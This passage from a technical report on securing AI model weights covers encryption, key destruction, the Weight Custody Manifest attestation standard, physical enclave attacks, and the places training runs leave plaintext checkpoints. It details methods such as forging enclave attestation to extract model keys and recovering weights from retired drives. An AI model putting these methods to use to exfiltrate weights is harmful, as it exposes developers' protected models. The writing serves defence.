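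A model in use could survive the loss of every wrapping key. Its weights are in the memory of running servers, and an authorized program could encrypt them again under a new key unless enclaves on the servers prevent this. The danger is greatest for archived models, or if a power failure stops every server at once.

Restoring a backup can also undo a key deletion. If a lab deletes a wrapping key on Monday and restores last week's HSM backup on Friday, the key comes back, along with access to any drive it protects. The lab therefore has to remove the key from old backups or destroy those backups.

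### Rules for encrypted drives that leave

According to the July 2025 draft of NIST's disposal guidance, a drive returned to the manufacturer under warranty has left the organization's control, but a drive sent for repair can still count as controlled if the contract protects the confidentiality of its data. The draft advises organizations to consider this difference when deciding how to sanitize a drive.

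Their draft advises against trusting cryptographic erase when the keys have been backed up or left with a third party, unless the organization is highly confident about how and where those copies were kept. A wrapping key in three HSMs and on two backup devices has five copies to account for.

By that standard, a drive that leaves while its wrapping key is still in service is encrypted but not sanitized. A lab that wants to follow the guidance should rewrap the data keys it still needs, then destroy every copy of the old wrapping key before it releases the drive. Doing this for batches of drives would be much less work than doing it one drive at a time.

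NIST published the final version in September 2025. According to NIST, it widens the range of keys that organizations may use for cryptographic erase and clarifies when externally managed keys are "potentially acceptable." Keys in a central HSM may therefore be acceptable, but the guidance does not approve them in every case. NIST writes its guidance for federal agencies, so a private lab can follow it voluntarily or because a contract requires it.

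NSA has stricter rules for classified data. Its Commercial Solutions for Classified program lets agencies protect stored data with commercial products if they use two independent layers of encryption, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data. The benefit largely disappears if both layers get their keys from the same HSM account, because a thief with access to that account can decrypt both. Google similarly encrypts data at both the storage-system and drive levels, using separate keys.

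The two-layer program protects data on devices in service, including ones that go missing, but it is not a disposal method. NSA's separate manual for disposing of classified storage relies on physical destruction, which for solid-state drives means incinerating them or grinding them into particles about 2 mm across.

RAND's newer advice also favors destruction. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) provides security controls for AI systems of all kinds. It recommends protecting weights with encryption at rest, hardware-based encryption and regular backups in secure locations. For decommissioned hardware on an organization's own premises, it calls for secure storage, chain-of-custody tracking and destruction. The stated purpose is to stop people from recovering data or weights from discarded or relocated equipment. The control makes no exception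 for encrypted drives, and the guide's basic controls for cloud computing include no equivalent.

Shredding the drives might not satisfy NIST, because Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against shredding or pulverizing storage media unless they hold only the least sensitive data. A lab that follows both documents would have to burn, melt or disintegrate its drives.

RAND's rule is a sensible default for an organization that cannot prove what its drives held. Destroying every working drive seems excessive against ordinary thieves if the lab has that proof. If it encrypted all data from the first write and then destroyed every copy of the wrapping key, anyone who bought a drive would have to break AES-256 to read the data. A foreign intelligence service, however, might have a copy of the key that the lab doesn't know about. A lab with weights valuable enough to attract such a service can afford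 to lose the drives' resale price, so it should destroy the drives as well as the keys.

### What AI labs have published

Leading labs have published general commitments to protect their weights but few details about storage encryption. In *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI wrote that it used key management services for sensitive information such as credentials, and that access to stored research weights required authorization. In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), it described a research goal of keeping weights encrypted until they were loaded onto a graphics processor. That goal is not evidence of how OpenAI stored weights at the time.

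The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* listed encryption among the measures Anthropic expected to use to protect sensitive assets. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) used RAND's security levels to recommend how well Google should protect models with particular dangerous abilities. Google has published far more about its storage encryption than the other two, but it did so as a cloud provider explaining its service to customers.

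These documents do not state whether the labs encrypt every training checkpoint before it reaches a drive, whether HSMs hold the wrapping keys, or how many people can restore a backup. They also do not explain what happens to drives that have held weights. Google resells some used drives but has not said whether any came from systems that stored Gemini models.

Staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the level 5 draft, but Thiergart and colleagues caution that a contributor's name does not imply endorsement. Their contributions also don't show that either company meets the draft's requirements.

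The labs may encrypt their weights without saying so publicly. At level 4, RAND tells organizations to treat important details of their weight security as sensitive, and a list of who holds the backup cards would help a thief. But good encryption does not depend on hiding its design. Google has described its key hierarchy publicly for years, and an AI lab could disclose as much about how it encrypts checkpoints, including whether it destroys the wrapping keys before drives leave the facility.

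## The Weight Custody Manifest: keys released only to verified enclaves

An HSM will unwrap a data key for any program with a valid credential, even on a server whose administrator is copying its memory. The Weight Custody Manifest is an open standard that adds a check of the server. The developer encrypts its weights, and a key service releases the key only to an enclave that proves it is running approved software. OPAQUE, which runs AI workloads in enclaves, released the standard in September 2026 as a developer preview with a Python software kit and public tests (Pogorelec, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, 2026).

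OPAQUE designed the Weight Custody Manifest for developers whose customers want to run a model on their own machines. Because the customer owns the drives that hold the encrypted weights, the developer cannot ensure that the drives are shredded. The customer's disposal contractor may be no more reliable than the moving company Morgan Stanley hired. The encryption therefore has to protect the weights even if disposal fails.

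### The manifest

The manifest is a signed file that identifies a set of weights and sets the conditions for unlocking them. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. Both the developer and a custodian, which runs the key service, sign it. The conditions include the hardware evidence that an enclave must supply and a list of accepted measurements. A measurement is a hash, a short value computed from the software in the enclave. Changing one byte of the software produces a completely different hash, so only the exact versions on the list are accepted.

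The key service, called the broker, keeps its own record of which manifest it accepts. Otherwise a thief could write a manifest that approves the thief's software, sign it with new keys and present it to the broker. CryptoTensors is open to the same attack if a key service trusts whichever signing key a file's header points to.

A retired drive may hold the manifest as well as the weights. Its new owner could learn from the manifest which software can open the model, but would still need the broker to release the key.

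### From challenge to key

An enclave gets the key in six steps:

1. The program in the enclave asks the broker for a challenge, a random number that the broker will accept only once.
2. The program creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and that key stays in the enclave's memory.
3. The processor signs a statement that covers the challenge, the enclave's measurement and the temporary public key. If the manifest requires a graphics processor (GPU), the GPU supplies signed evidence too.
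4. The broker checks the signatures, traces the certificates back to the chip's manufacturer and confirms that nobody has revoked them. It also checks that the challenge is fresh and that the measurement is on the manifest's list.
5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Otherwise it sends no key.
6. The program decrypts the key, then uses it to decrypt the weights inside the enclave.

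The challenge stops an attacker from reusing a statement recorded last week. The temporary key protects against an attacker who controls the host and relays messages between a real enclave and the broker. Intel and AMD processors let a program add 64 bytes of its own to the signed statement, which is enough for a 512-bit hash such as

d = H(challenge ‖ public key),

where ‖ means joining the two values end to end. If the attacker substitutes another public key, the hash no longer matches d, and changing d would invalidate the processor's signature. If the attacker leaves the key alone, only the enclave can decrypt the broker's reply.

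If the host records its network traffic on a drive that someone later sells, the recording will contain the encrypted key, but the private key needed to decrypt it disappeared when the enclave shut down. The operator still should not keep such recordings, because a large quantum computer could break the public-key methods in common use.

The check on the GPU works in a similar way. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes it for NVIDIA's Hopper generation. The GPU signs its report with a key it derives at startup and certifies that key with a permanent identity key built into the chip. The verifier asks NVIDIA's online service whether the certificates are still valid. It then downloads reference measurements for the GPU's driver and firmware and compares them with the report. Without this check, a genuine enclave on the main processor might send decrypted weights to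 a GPU with its protections switched off.

The AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic had already described much the same exchange, including the temporary key, in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). The Weight Custody Manifest mainly adds a shared format for the conditions, which both the developer and the custodian can inspect and sign.

### What OPAQUE has tested

According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100, a Hopper GPU, and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Two independent builds of the software kit also produced identical output across 5,948 files, which helps outsiders confirm that the kit matches its source code.

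The downloadable kit provides a much weaker demonstration. Its introductory example runs the broker and the model server in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic hardware evidence and a placeholder key. In a similar example, the software released the placeholder key when Siddique sent a request with an approved measurement and refused a request with a changed measurement. The example did not start an enclave or load any weights.

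The 91 public tests cover manifest signatures, the decision to release a key, custody while a model is running, and models derived from other models. All pass, but they use synthetic certificates instead of the manufacturers' and skip the cryptographic check of GPU evidence. Siddique calls the run a self-test, not an independent certification.

A developer therefore has to test the standard on the type of machine its customers will use. The developer should also load a model, shut the machine down and search its disks for plaintext, because the public tests cannot show whether the serving program leaves weights there.

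### Who controls the key

NVIDIA has published a reference architecture, a design for other companies to follow, for the same situation. It presents the architecture as a way for customers to run proprietary models on their own premises while keeping customer data hidden from the developer and the weights hidden from the customer. Its *Trust & Threat Model* sets out what each party controls. The table compares the architecture with the other two designs.

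| | Weight Custody Manifest | NVIDIA | Pattern Labs and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the release conditions | The developer and the custodian together | The developer | The developer |
| Who runs the key service | The custodian | A key-release authority | The developer, through a cloud account, on its own machine or in an enclave |
| Who must not see the weights | The customer | The customer, the server operator and application programmers | The cloud company and the model's users |

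In all three designs, someone who controls the key service may be able to get the weights without attacking an enclave. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker takes over a developer's administrator account at Amazon's cloud service, finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the access policy on their key and decrypts them. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats that its architecture does not cover.

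A dishonest custodian with full control of the broker could bypass the two signatures on a Weight Custody Manifest by altering the broker to accept a different manifest or skip the checks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that the developer loses its assurance whenever another party runs the key service and only software policies protect the keys. The developer should therefore be its own custodian, even if the customer owns all the other machines.

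The developer could also run the key service inside an enclave, as RAND's level 4 effectively requires. But some enclaves have no permanent storage that only they can read, so the key would not survive a restart. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention keeping the enclave running all the time, with the key in its memory. A power failure would then destroy the key and make the weights permanently unreadable. Several enclaves in different buildings could restore the key to one another, much as Google's Root Keystore machines do, but the developer would have more copies of the key to destroy when it retired a drive.

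For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when an enclave needs to load the weights. This would suit archived models and old checkpoints. If the service were online for ten minutes a day, an attacker with a stolen credential would be unable to reach it for more than 99 percent of the day.

### What changes for the host's drives

With an enclave, the host's operating system handles only ciphertext and never has the key. If the host crashes and saves its memory to disk, the file contains no readable weights. The host also doesn't need a key in a configuration file or environment variable. NVIDIA says its architecture protects against host administrators who read an enclave's memory and attackers who try to take unencrypted weights from a disk.

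Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker may already control the storage that holds the encrypted weights. Someone who buys one retired drive has less access than that.

Plaintext can still reach the host's drives through the enclave's own disk. Many enclaves, including those created by Intel's TDX, are complete virtual machines whose files the host stores on its physical drives. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), by Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, reports that TDX does not protect the file system automatically, so users have to add disk encryption themselves. Without it, a serving program that unpacks the weights into a temporary folder writes plaintext to the host's drive. Attestation would not detect this if the manifest listed that version of the program as approved.

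Temporary files are easy to protect. When the virtual machine starts, it can generate a random key and use dm-crypt to encrypt its temporary folders and swap space. The key exists only in the enclave's memory, so the files become unreadable when the machine shuts down. Files that must survive a restart need a key from the broker.

Decrypting the weights only on the GPU would avoid much of this problem. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which the server just forwards ciphertext to the GPU, so no program on the main processor has plaintext to write to a disk. If an enclave on the main processor instead decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the GPU, that enclave's disk needs protection.

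Schambach and colleagues warn that a Kubernetes administrator can also use a standard command to get inside one of these enclave virtual machines with full privileges, and could then look for the key or copy decrypted weights to a disk. Their system, EnclaveX, disables memory dumps inside the virtual machine and releases keys only to the attested application, not to the whole machine. A developer needs a similar safeguard if the customer's staff manage the cluster.

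### Approved software can still write plaintext

A measurement identifies a program but does not show that it is safe. Siddique points out that a program with an approved export function still has that function after attestation. The program could save the weights to an unencrypted disk or send them over the network. NVIDIA likewise excludes flaws in the software that runs the model.

Attestation makes code review more useful. Reviewers can check one version of the serving program for anything that writes weights to disk, and the broker will release keys only to servers running that version. With 10,000 ordinary servers, reviewers would have to trust that nobody had changed the program on any of them.

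They also need to know that the running program came from the code they read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, in which each party builds the program from the same source and checks that the results are identical. They advise including as little third-party software as possible, because any library in the enclave might contain a flaw that exposes the weights. The broker must also refuse keys to enclaves in debug mode, because that mode lets an attacker on the host inspect the enclave.

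None of this protects copies that existed before the weights reached the enclave. If the developer trained the model on ordinary servers, the developer's drives may already hold the finished weights in plaintext. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying those copies once the encrypted version is ready. On solid-state drives, overwriting may not remove them completely.

### Revoking access

A developer can withdraw permission after it has released a key. Under the Weight Custody Manifest, an enclave must renew its authorization at set intervals. If it fails, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key.

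If the interval is an hour, an enclave that renewed at 9:00 could keep running until 10:00 even if the developer withdrew permission at 9:05. The enclave also needs a clock that the host cannot slow down, or it could keep running for much longer than an hour. Siddique cautions that the standard's Python code cannot by itself guarantee that the key is gone from memory.

Revocation has no effect on a data key that someone copied before 9:05, which will still decrypt drives sold years earlier.

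Developers also need to withdraw approval from old software. Suppose a customer sells a drive in 2027 that holds encrypted weights and a copy of the enclave program, which is not secret. In 2028, researchers discover a flaw in that program. If the broker still approves it, the drive's new owner could run the flawed version on a rented server with enclave support, present a genuine attestation, and try to extract the key.

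Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. They advise removing an enclave's access to keys as soon as the developer retires it. The broker should also require an ordinary credential, because attestation does not by itself show who is operating the server.

### What it costs on Blackwell GPUs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads with the enclave features on and off, on one server with eight B200 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, whose name suggests a commercial interest in the result, but they published the unfavorable figures too.

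| Workload | Cost of the enclave features |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, with patched software | Under 1% less output |
| Running a model on one GPU, with unpatched software | 34–39% less output |
| Running a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% less output |
| Running that model on eight GPUs | About 3% less output |
| Running that model on eight GPUs, with short answers | About 14% less output |
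| Training a 41-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs | 13% more time per step |
| Training that model with one-byte numbers | 24% more time per step |

The calculations on the GPU take almost no extra time. Most of the cost comes from encrypted communication. Each command from the main processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, and in one test the software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation:

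185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds.

The step took 4.5 milliseconds without the enclave features, and the extra commands made it about 50% longer. Software can avoid most of this delay by sending the commands in one bundle. When a model runs on several GPUs, the GPUs also encrypt the data they exchange, and better software cannot entirely remove that overhead.

Differences in software and workload probably explain much of the spread in other results. Chrapek and colleagues measured a loss of 4 to 8 percent on H100 GPUs. On an H200, Schambach and colleagues measured overheads of 35 to 63 percent for a small model, and the overhead was lowest when the server handled the most requests at once.

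Loading a model also takes longer. Across Asad and Grunseid's tests, the encrypted link to the GPU carried 3.5 to 10 GB per second, compared with about 52 without encryption. At those speeds, filling a B200's 183 GB of usable memory takes 18 to 52 seconds instead of about 4. The delay matters little for a model that then runs for weeks. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation takes.

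### Training checkpoints

These designs cover inference, which means running a finished model. NVIDIA wrote its architecture for inference, Pattern Labs and Anthropic explicitly exclude training from theirs, and OPAQUE's examples are of software that serves a model. So none of the three protects the checkpoints that a training run writes.

The tests by Asad and Grunseid show that training with enclaves is possible, but enclaves slow training more than they slow inference. With a 13 percent slowdown, a 100-day run would take 113 days. If we assume the computing for the original run cost $200 million, the extra time would cost $26 million.

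The overhead might be even higher for a large run, which connects thousands of servers, because the tests covered only one. With the enclave features on, a GPU cannot exchange data directly with the network card, so data has to pass through the main processors of both servers. The tests did not measure the resulting delay.

A large cluster can encrypt its checkpoints in ordinary memory within seconds, so spending that much just to protect retired drives makes no sense. Training inside enclaves is worth considering if the lab also needs to protect the weights from its own administrators or from intruders on its servers.

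### Does Blackwell encrypt GPU memory?

Published descriptions disagree on whether weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights do, but they measured speed and took the security features as given. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) write in *CloakLM* that Hopper and Blackwell restrict access to that memory but leave its contents in plaintext, because encrypting it would slow the GPU too much. They were proposing an extra defense for GPU memory, so they had an interest in pointing out the gap.

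NVIDIA's threat model does not specify whether weights are encrypted in GPU memory. NVIDIA says that people with privileged access should not be able to see weights or decrypted memory "through normal platform control," and it excludes physical attacks. Access restrictions could meet that requirement without memory encryption, so a developer should plan as if the weights are in plaintext in GPU memory.

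The answer makes no difference to someone with a retired drive. GPU memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, and the drive holds a copy only if software wrote one there.

### Physical attacks on running enclaves

In late 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat enclaves when the attacker has physical access to the server. Researchers at several institutions, including KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, developed Battering RAM. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and worked with others on TEE.fail. DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are generations of server memory. SGX isolates a single program, while TDX and SEV-SNP isolate whole virtual machines.

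| Attack | Equipment cost | Enclaves affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Read protected memory on Intel and defeated attestation on AMD |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Recovered an attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Recovered secret keys, including attestation keys in some cases |

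An attestation key signs the statements about what an enclave is running, so anyone who has the key can forge them. TEE.fail showed that stolen keys could also undermine NVIDIA's GPU protections by making a workload appear to run in an enclave when it did not.

Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves are not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA's architecture is not meant to resist physical attacks either. According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE refers users to the research and does not claim to have solved the problem. RAND's level 4 requires enclaves with protection against physical attack, so the affected products appear to fall short.

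A post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, estimates that the TEE.fail attack costs $1,000 and takes 15 minutes. It argues that a data center's physical security is the only barrier to the attack, and that an insider with brief access could get past it.

### Forged attestation and a retired drive

The attacks require a running server, so they do not directly help someone who has only a drive, but the server does not have to be the developer's. An attacker could buy a machine and use its attestation key to forge a statement that the approved software is running in an enclave. The statement would include a temporary public key whose private key the attacker holds.

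The signature would be valid, but as Pogorelec notes, it cannot show whether an attacker has extracted the key that made it. If the broker accepted the statement and required nothing else, it would send the model's key, and the attacker could decrypt the weights on the drive.

Guards at the developer's data center cannot prevent this if the broker accepts any genuine chip. The broker should accept only machines on an approved list. Suppose each machine has a one-in-a-million chance per year that someone secretly extracts its attestation key. If the broker accepts a million machines around the world, the chance that at least one key leaks in a year is

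1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

If it accepts only 10,000 known machines, the chance is about 1 percent. Manufacturers can revoke a leaked attestation key only after they learn about the leak.

The broker should require a valid credential in addition to attestation, and accept requests only from approved networks. An attacker with a forged attestation statement would then also need a credential and access to an approved network. Dropping the credential check because attestation seems stronger would make it easier to decrypt retired drives with a forged statement.

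Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that thieves may keep encrypted weights until they find a way to decrypt them. A new attack on enclaves could provide that way long before anyone builds a suitable quantum computer. If the developer destroys every copy of the wrapping key before the drive leaves, the broker has no key to release, even if it receives a perfectly forged attestation.

The developer may not know when a drive leaves a customer's premises. It can prepare for this by encrypting a separate copy of the model for each customer, with separate data and wrapping keys. When a customer's contract ends, the developer can destroy that customer's wrapping key without affecting other customers.

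## Llama 3: where a training run leaves copies of its weights

A developer can send customers an encrypted model and still have readable copies on its own drives, because a training run saves the weights repeatedly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on a family of language models, describes the storage used for one large run. Meta later released the weights from that run to the public, so a retired drive that held them would reveal nothing secret today, but other developers save weights in much the same way and intend to keep them private.

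### Meta's storage cluster

The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on up to 16,000 GPUs. The run's storage consisted of 7,500 servers with solid-state drives. They could store 240 petabytes in total, or 32 TB each, and take in 2 TB per second steadily and 7 TB per second at peak.

Each GPU saved its own part of the checkpoint, between 1 MB and 4 GB. Meta does not give the total, but at 14 bytes per parameter it would be

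405 × 10⁹ parameters × 14 bytes ≈ 5.7 TB,

which the cluster could absorb in about three seconds at its steady rate. Meta saved checkpoints for debugging as well as for recovery, which is a reason to keep old ones. Its engineers do not mention encryption in their description of the storage, but that is weak evidence that they did without it.

Meta (2026) describes a newer design, in which many of its training jobs are moving to an object store, a service that programs reach over the network. The store uses spare memory in the GPU servers as a shared cache for popular data such as model weights, and this cache serves about 80 percent of requests. It leaves nothing on a drive, but Meta also caches training data on the flash drives inside the GPU servers. A developer that cached its weights the same way would leave pieces of them on the drives of every server that read them.

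### One checkpoint, eight stops

The table follows a checkpoint through a cluster in which the training program does not encrypt it. Practice varies between labs, especially on deletion.

| Stop | Plaintext? | Drive it touches | When it is normally gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Yes | None | Soon after power-off |
| Host memory | Yes | None, apart from swap and crash dumps | When the next save reuses the space |
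| Training server's own drive | Yes | The flash drives in that server | When a script deletes it to make room |
| Shared storage | Yes, unless the storage service encrypts it | Hundreds or thousands of drives | When a retention rule expires |
| Backup | Yes, unless the backup software encrypts it | Drives or tapes, often at another site | After months or years |
| Format conversion | Yes | The converting machine's drive, or shared storage | When an engineer remembers to delete it |
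| Evaluation | Yes | The evaluation server's drive | When its cache fills up |
| Inference | Yes | A drive in each inference server | When a new model replaces it |

For files on flash drives, the last column shows only when the file disappears from view, since old data can survive in spare blocks.

### From GPU memory to a drive

Writing terabytes to storage is slow, so current systems copy the checkpoint to host memory (the server's ordinary RAM) and let training continue while another program writes it to storage. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. During pretraining, Reflection saved a full 7.7 TB checkpoint every 250 steps. In the later reinforcement learning stage, which trained the model on its own attempts at tasks, it saved a 14.5 TB checkpoint every two steps.

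Beam's checkpoint writer runs separately from the training job, so it can finish writing a checkpoint after the job has crashed. This helps recovery, but it also means that an engineer who notices encryption is off and kills the job may not stop the unencrypted checkpoint from reaching storage.

Some systems save checkpoints without using the server's own drive. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) sets aside 80 GB of host memory on each server and sends the checkpoint from there to a shared file system. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps recent updates in the memory of both the server and a neighboring server, so that a run can recover quickly if one machine fails. It deletes the memory copies only once a full checkpoint is safe in remote storage.

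Other systems save checkpoints to the local drive because it is fast. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on four servers, one of which does the training. That server saves a full 923 GB checkpoint to its own flash storage in about 70 seconds. The developers accept that they will lose the checkpoint if somebody replaces the server, but whoever receives the old server gets the whole checkpoint without having to collect pieces from other machines.

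Shared storage may make more copies of the data. Meta's older object store replicated everything between regions by default, so one checkpoint could end up on drives in several data centers, each with its own staff and schedule for retiring drives.

### Conversion, evaluation and inference

A training checkpoint is split into many parts, but most programs that run models expect a few ordinary files, so someone has to convert it. AWS's *Checkpointing using SMP* gives a method for the end of training in which one server gathers the entire model in its memory and writes it out as a single file. Before that file exists, a thief might need hundreds of drives to collect the weights.

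Converting a checkpoint to Hugging Face's format may leave more than one copy of the weights. According to the developers of PyTorch, a widely used training framework, users previously had to pass the files through local storage to get them into that format. PyTorch can now write the format directly to the storage the user chooses, but labs with older scripts may still have complete models on the machines that ran those scripts.

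Researchers also test models during training, which doesn't require the optimizer's values. In the experiments for *LayerCheck* (2026), every checkpoint included an extra copy of the weights for evaluation, stored at two bytes per weight. FlashNext-RL likewise writes a separate version of about 225 GB for evaluation and serving. To save space, it keeps one copy of the files that never change and hard-links them into each checkpoint's folder. A hard link is an additional name for the same data, so deleting one folder doesn't remove the data if another link remains. A cleanup script can therefore report that it deleted a checkpoint while part of the model is still in an ordinary readable file.

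Inference servers can run a model without storing it on their drives. After each training step, FlashNext-RL sends about 260 GB of new weights over the network into the memory of 24 inference GPUs, in less than 20 seconds on average. A commercial service more often loads a finished model from each server's own drive, so if 1,000 servers run the model, their drives hold 1,000 complete copies.

### Copies that nobody planned

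Besides these files, ordinary software leaves weights on drives in at least four ways.

**Swap.** The checkpoint buffers in Beam and FlashNext-RL are "pinned," so the operating system cannot move them to disk when memory runs short. A conversion script that loads a whole model usually does not pin its memory. When the script ends, the system marks its swap space as free but does not erase it.

**Crash dumps.** When a program crashes, some debugging tools save the GPU's memory as well as the program's. The dumps stay until an engineer or a cleanup job deletes them. Engineers sometimes copy them to another machine to investigate the crash, or send them to a vendor.

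**Download caches.** Hugging Face's software keeps the models it downloads in a hidden folder in the user's home directory until someone deletes them. A researcher who deletes the working copy can easily forget the cached one. If an engineer builds the weights into a container image, every server that runs the image also keeps a copy on disk.

**Temporary files.** Many programs write a large file under a temporary name and rename it once it is complete. If the program crashes partway through, the partial file remains, and the cleanup script may not recognize its name. Many servers clear their temporary folders at restart, but a training server may run for months without restarting.

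RAND lists leftover training checkpoints and researchers' temporary copies among the ways thieves could get around a lab's main defenses. The danger is that nobody knows the copies exist, so nobody encrypts them or records which drives hold them.

### Fourteen gigabytes or the whole model

How much a thief gains from one drive depends on which of these copies it held. Suppose a storage system spreads a 14 TB checkpoint evenly over 1,000 drives. Each drive then holds

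14 TB ÷ 1,000 = 14 GB.

Only 2 GB of that is working weights, enough for a billion of the model's trillion parameters.

If the lab serves the same model with its weights rounded to four bits, the whole model takes up 500 GB, and a common 7.68 TB server drive has room for fifteen models of that size. One drive from an inference server can therefore be worth far more to a thief than one from the storage cluster, although the file on it is much smaller than the checkpoint. Four-bit serving is a realistic assumption, since Reflection supports a four-bit format for Beam, in which the model would take up about 250 GB.

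When RAND proposed limits on how much data researchers could take out of a secure system, it warned that four-bit versions of a model perform decently, so a thief may not need the full-precision weights. It also suggested that 25 percent of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities in a mixture-of-experts model, which is divided into many blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. For the trillion-parameter model, a quarter of the weights at four bits each is 125 GB, one sixteenth of the 2 TB that all the weights occupy at two bytes each.

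At the other end, RAND thought it unclear whether 1 percent of the weights would be useful to anyone. These are judgments from 2024, not measurements, and RAND advised developers to leave a large margin. Still, one storage drive holds 0.1 percent of the weights, well below the range that worried RAND, while the inference server holds a complete copy.

Old checkpoints weaken the protection that comes from spreading data out. Suppose the lab keeps 100 checkpoints from the run, and the storage system distributes the pieces of each one afresh, at random. A single drive then has 1.4 TB of checkpoint data. The share of the working weights for which it holds at least one version is

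1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 percent.

A thief with 50 of the 1,000 drives has 5 percent of each checkpoint, and the share rises to

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4 percent.

The thief would still have to work out where each piece belongs. The pieces would also come from different points in training, so the assembled model would probably perform worse than any one of the checkpoints. The mismatch would be smaller for checkpoints from late in the run, when the weights change slowly. If the storage system always puts the same part of the model on the same drives, 50 drives cover only 5 percent of the model, but a lab that sells plaintext drives in batches should not count on that placement.

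### Working drives in broken servers

Failed drives are only a small part of the problem. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training, of which faulty GPUs caused 148 and solid-state drives caused three. The count leaves out drives that failed in the storage cluster without stopping the run, so it does not measure how many drives Meta retired. But it suggests that when a GPU server needs repair, its drives are usually still working.

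Reflection's repair system tries a software reboot or a power cycle for some faults and hands the machine over to the vendor for others. The company does not say what happens to the drives. A server with a dead GPU may be too broken to wipe its drives, so a lab with the same procedure should either remove them before the handover or make sure in advance that they hold only ciphertext.

Checkpointing also wears drives out. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) reports that saving a checkpoint every 100 steps wrote the full capacity of a 7.68 TB drive two to three times a day. The manufacturer rated the drive for one full write a day over five years, so at that rate it would reach its rated limit in 20 to 30 months. Saving every 1,000 steps wrote about 2.5 TB a day. A lab that saves often to local flash therefore has more drives to retire, and each has held many versions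 of the weights.

### Encrypting before the first write

The most direct remedy is to encrypt the checkpoint while it is still in host memory. In a system like Beam's, the separate program that writes checkpoints is a natural place to do this, because all the data passes through it on the way to storage. The files could use the encrypted formats in MindSpore or CryptoTensors.

A large cluster can encrypt a checkpoint within seconds while training continues. Memory may be a bigger obstacle. The training server in FlashNext-RL has about 2 TB of memory, and the model and optimizer use most of it. At one stage, the checkpoint software made a temporary copy of nearly everything it saved, about 940 GiB, and the developers had to remove that step to make local checkpoints possible. Holding a complete encrypted copy in memory would bring the problem back, so encryption software should encrypt a small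 block, write it and reuse the space. With eight 64 MiB blocks in progress at once, it would need about half a gigabyte.

Encryption at this point protects the local drive, shared storage and the backup. It ends when a conversion or evaluation program decrypts the weights, so each program must encrypt its output. A lab can have fewer programs to check if it converts checkpoints on a few designated machines and has the others load the encrypted result straight into memory.

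### Disk keys that disappear at restart

Nobody needs the data in swap space and temporary folders after a restart, so an ordinary server, like an enclave, can encrypt it with a random key held only in memory. On Linux, this takes one line in a configuration file. ArchWiki, the Arch Linux community's manual, gives an example for swap, and Igalia, a software consultancy, applies the same method to the partition for temporary files.

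A restart or a power failure destroys the key, which has the same effect as a cryptographic erase but requires no command. This works even if the drive has failed and no longer responds, or if a technician pulls the server out of the rack without telling anyone. There is also no key backup or key service for an attacker to target.

The main drawback of a temporary key is that a restart makes everything on the partition unreadable. Reflection had several power failures that took down its entire fleet. If all its servers had kept local checkpoints under temporary keys, each of those failures would have destroyed every local copy, and the run would have had to resume from the last checkpoint in shared storage. Local checkpoints that must survive a restart need a key from the key management service. A model cache can use a temporary key, but the server has to download the model again each time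 it starts.

Temporary keys also leave engineers unable to read a crash dump after a fault restarts the whole server, which is when they will want it. IBM's *Setting up an encrypted swap disk*, which covers Linux on IBM mainframes, warns against random keys on systems that may suspend and resume or move to another host while running. ArchWiki calls it dangerous to identify the swap disk by a simple device name during setup, because these names can change between restarts and the system might then overwrite a different disk.

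### Servers without drives, swap or dumps

A server with no drive cannot leave weights on one. It starts up over the network and loads the model from shared storage into memory. The price is a slower restart after an outage. If 1,000 inference servers each need a 500 GB model, they must load 500 TB in total. From a storage cluster as fast as the one Meta used for Llama 3, that takes

500 TB ÷ 2 TB per second = 250 seconds.

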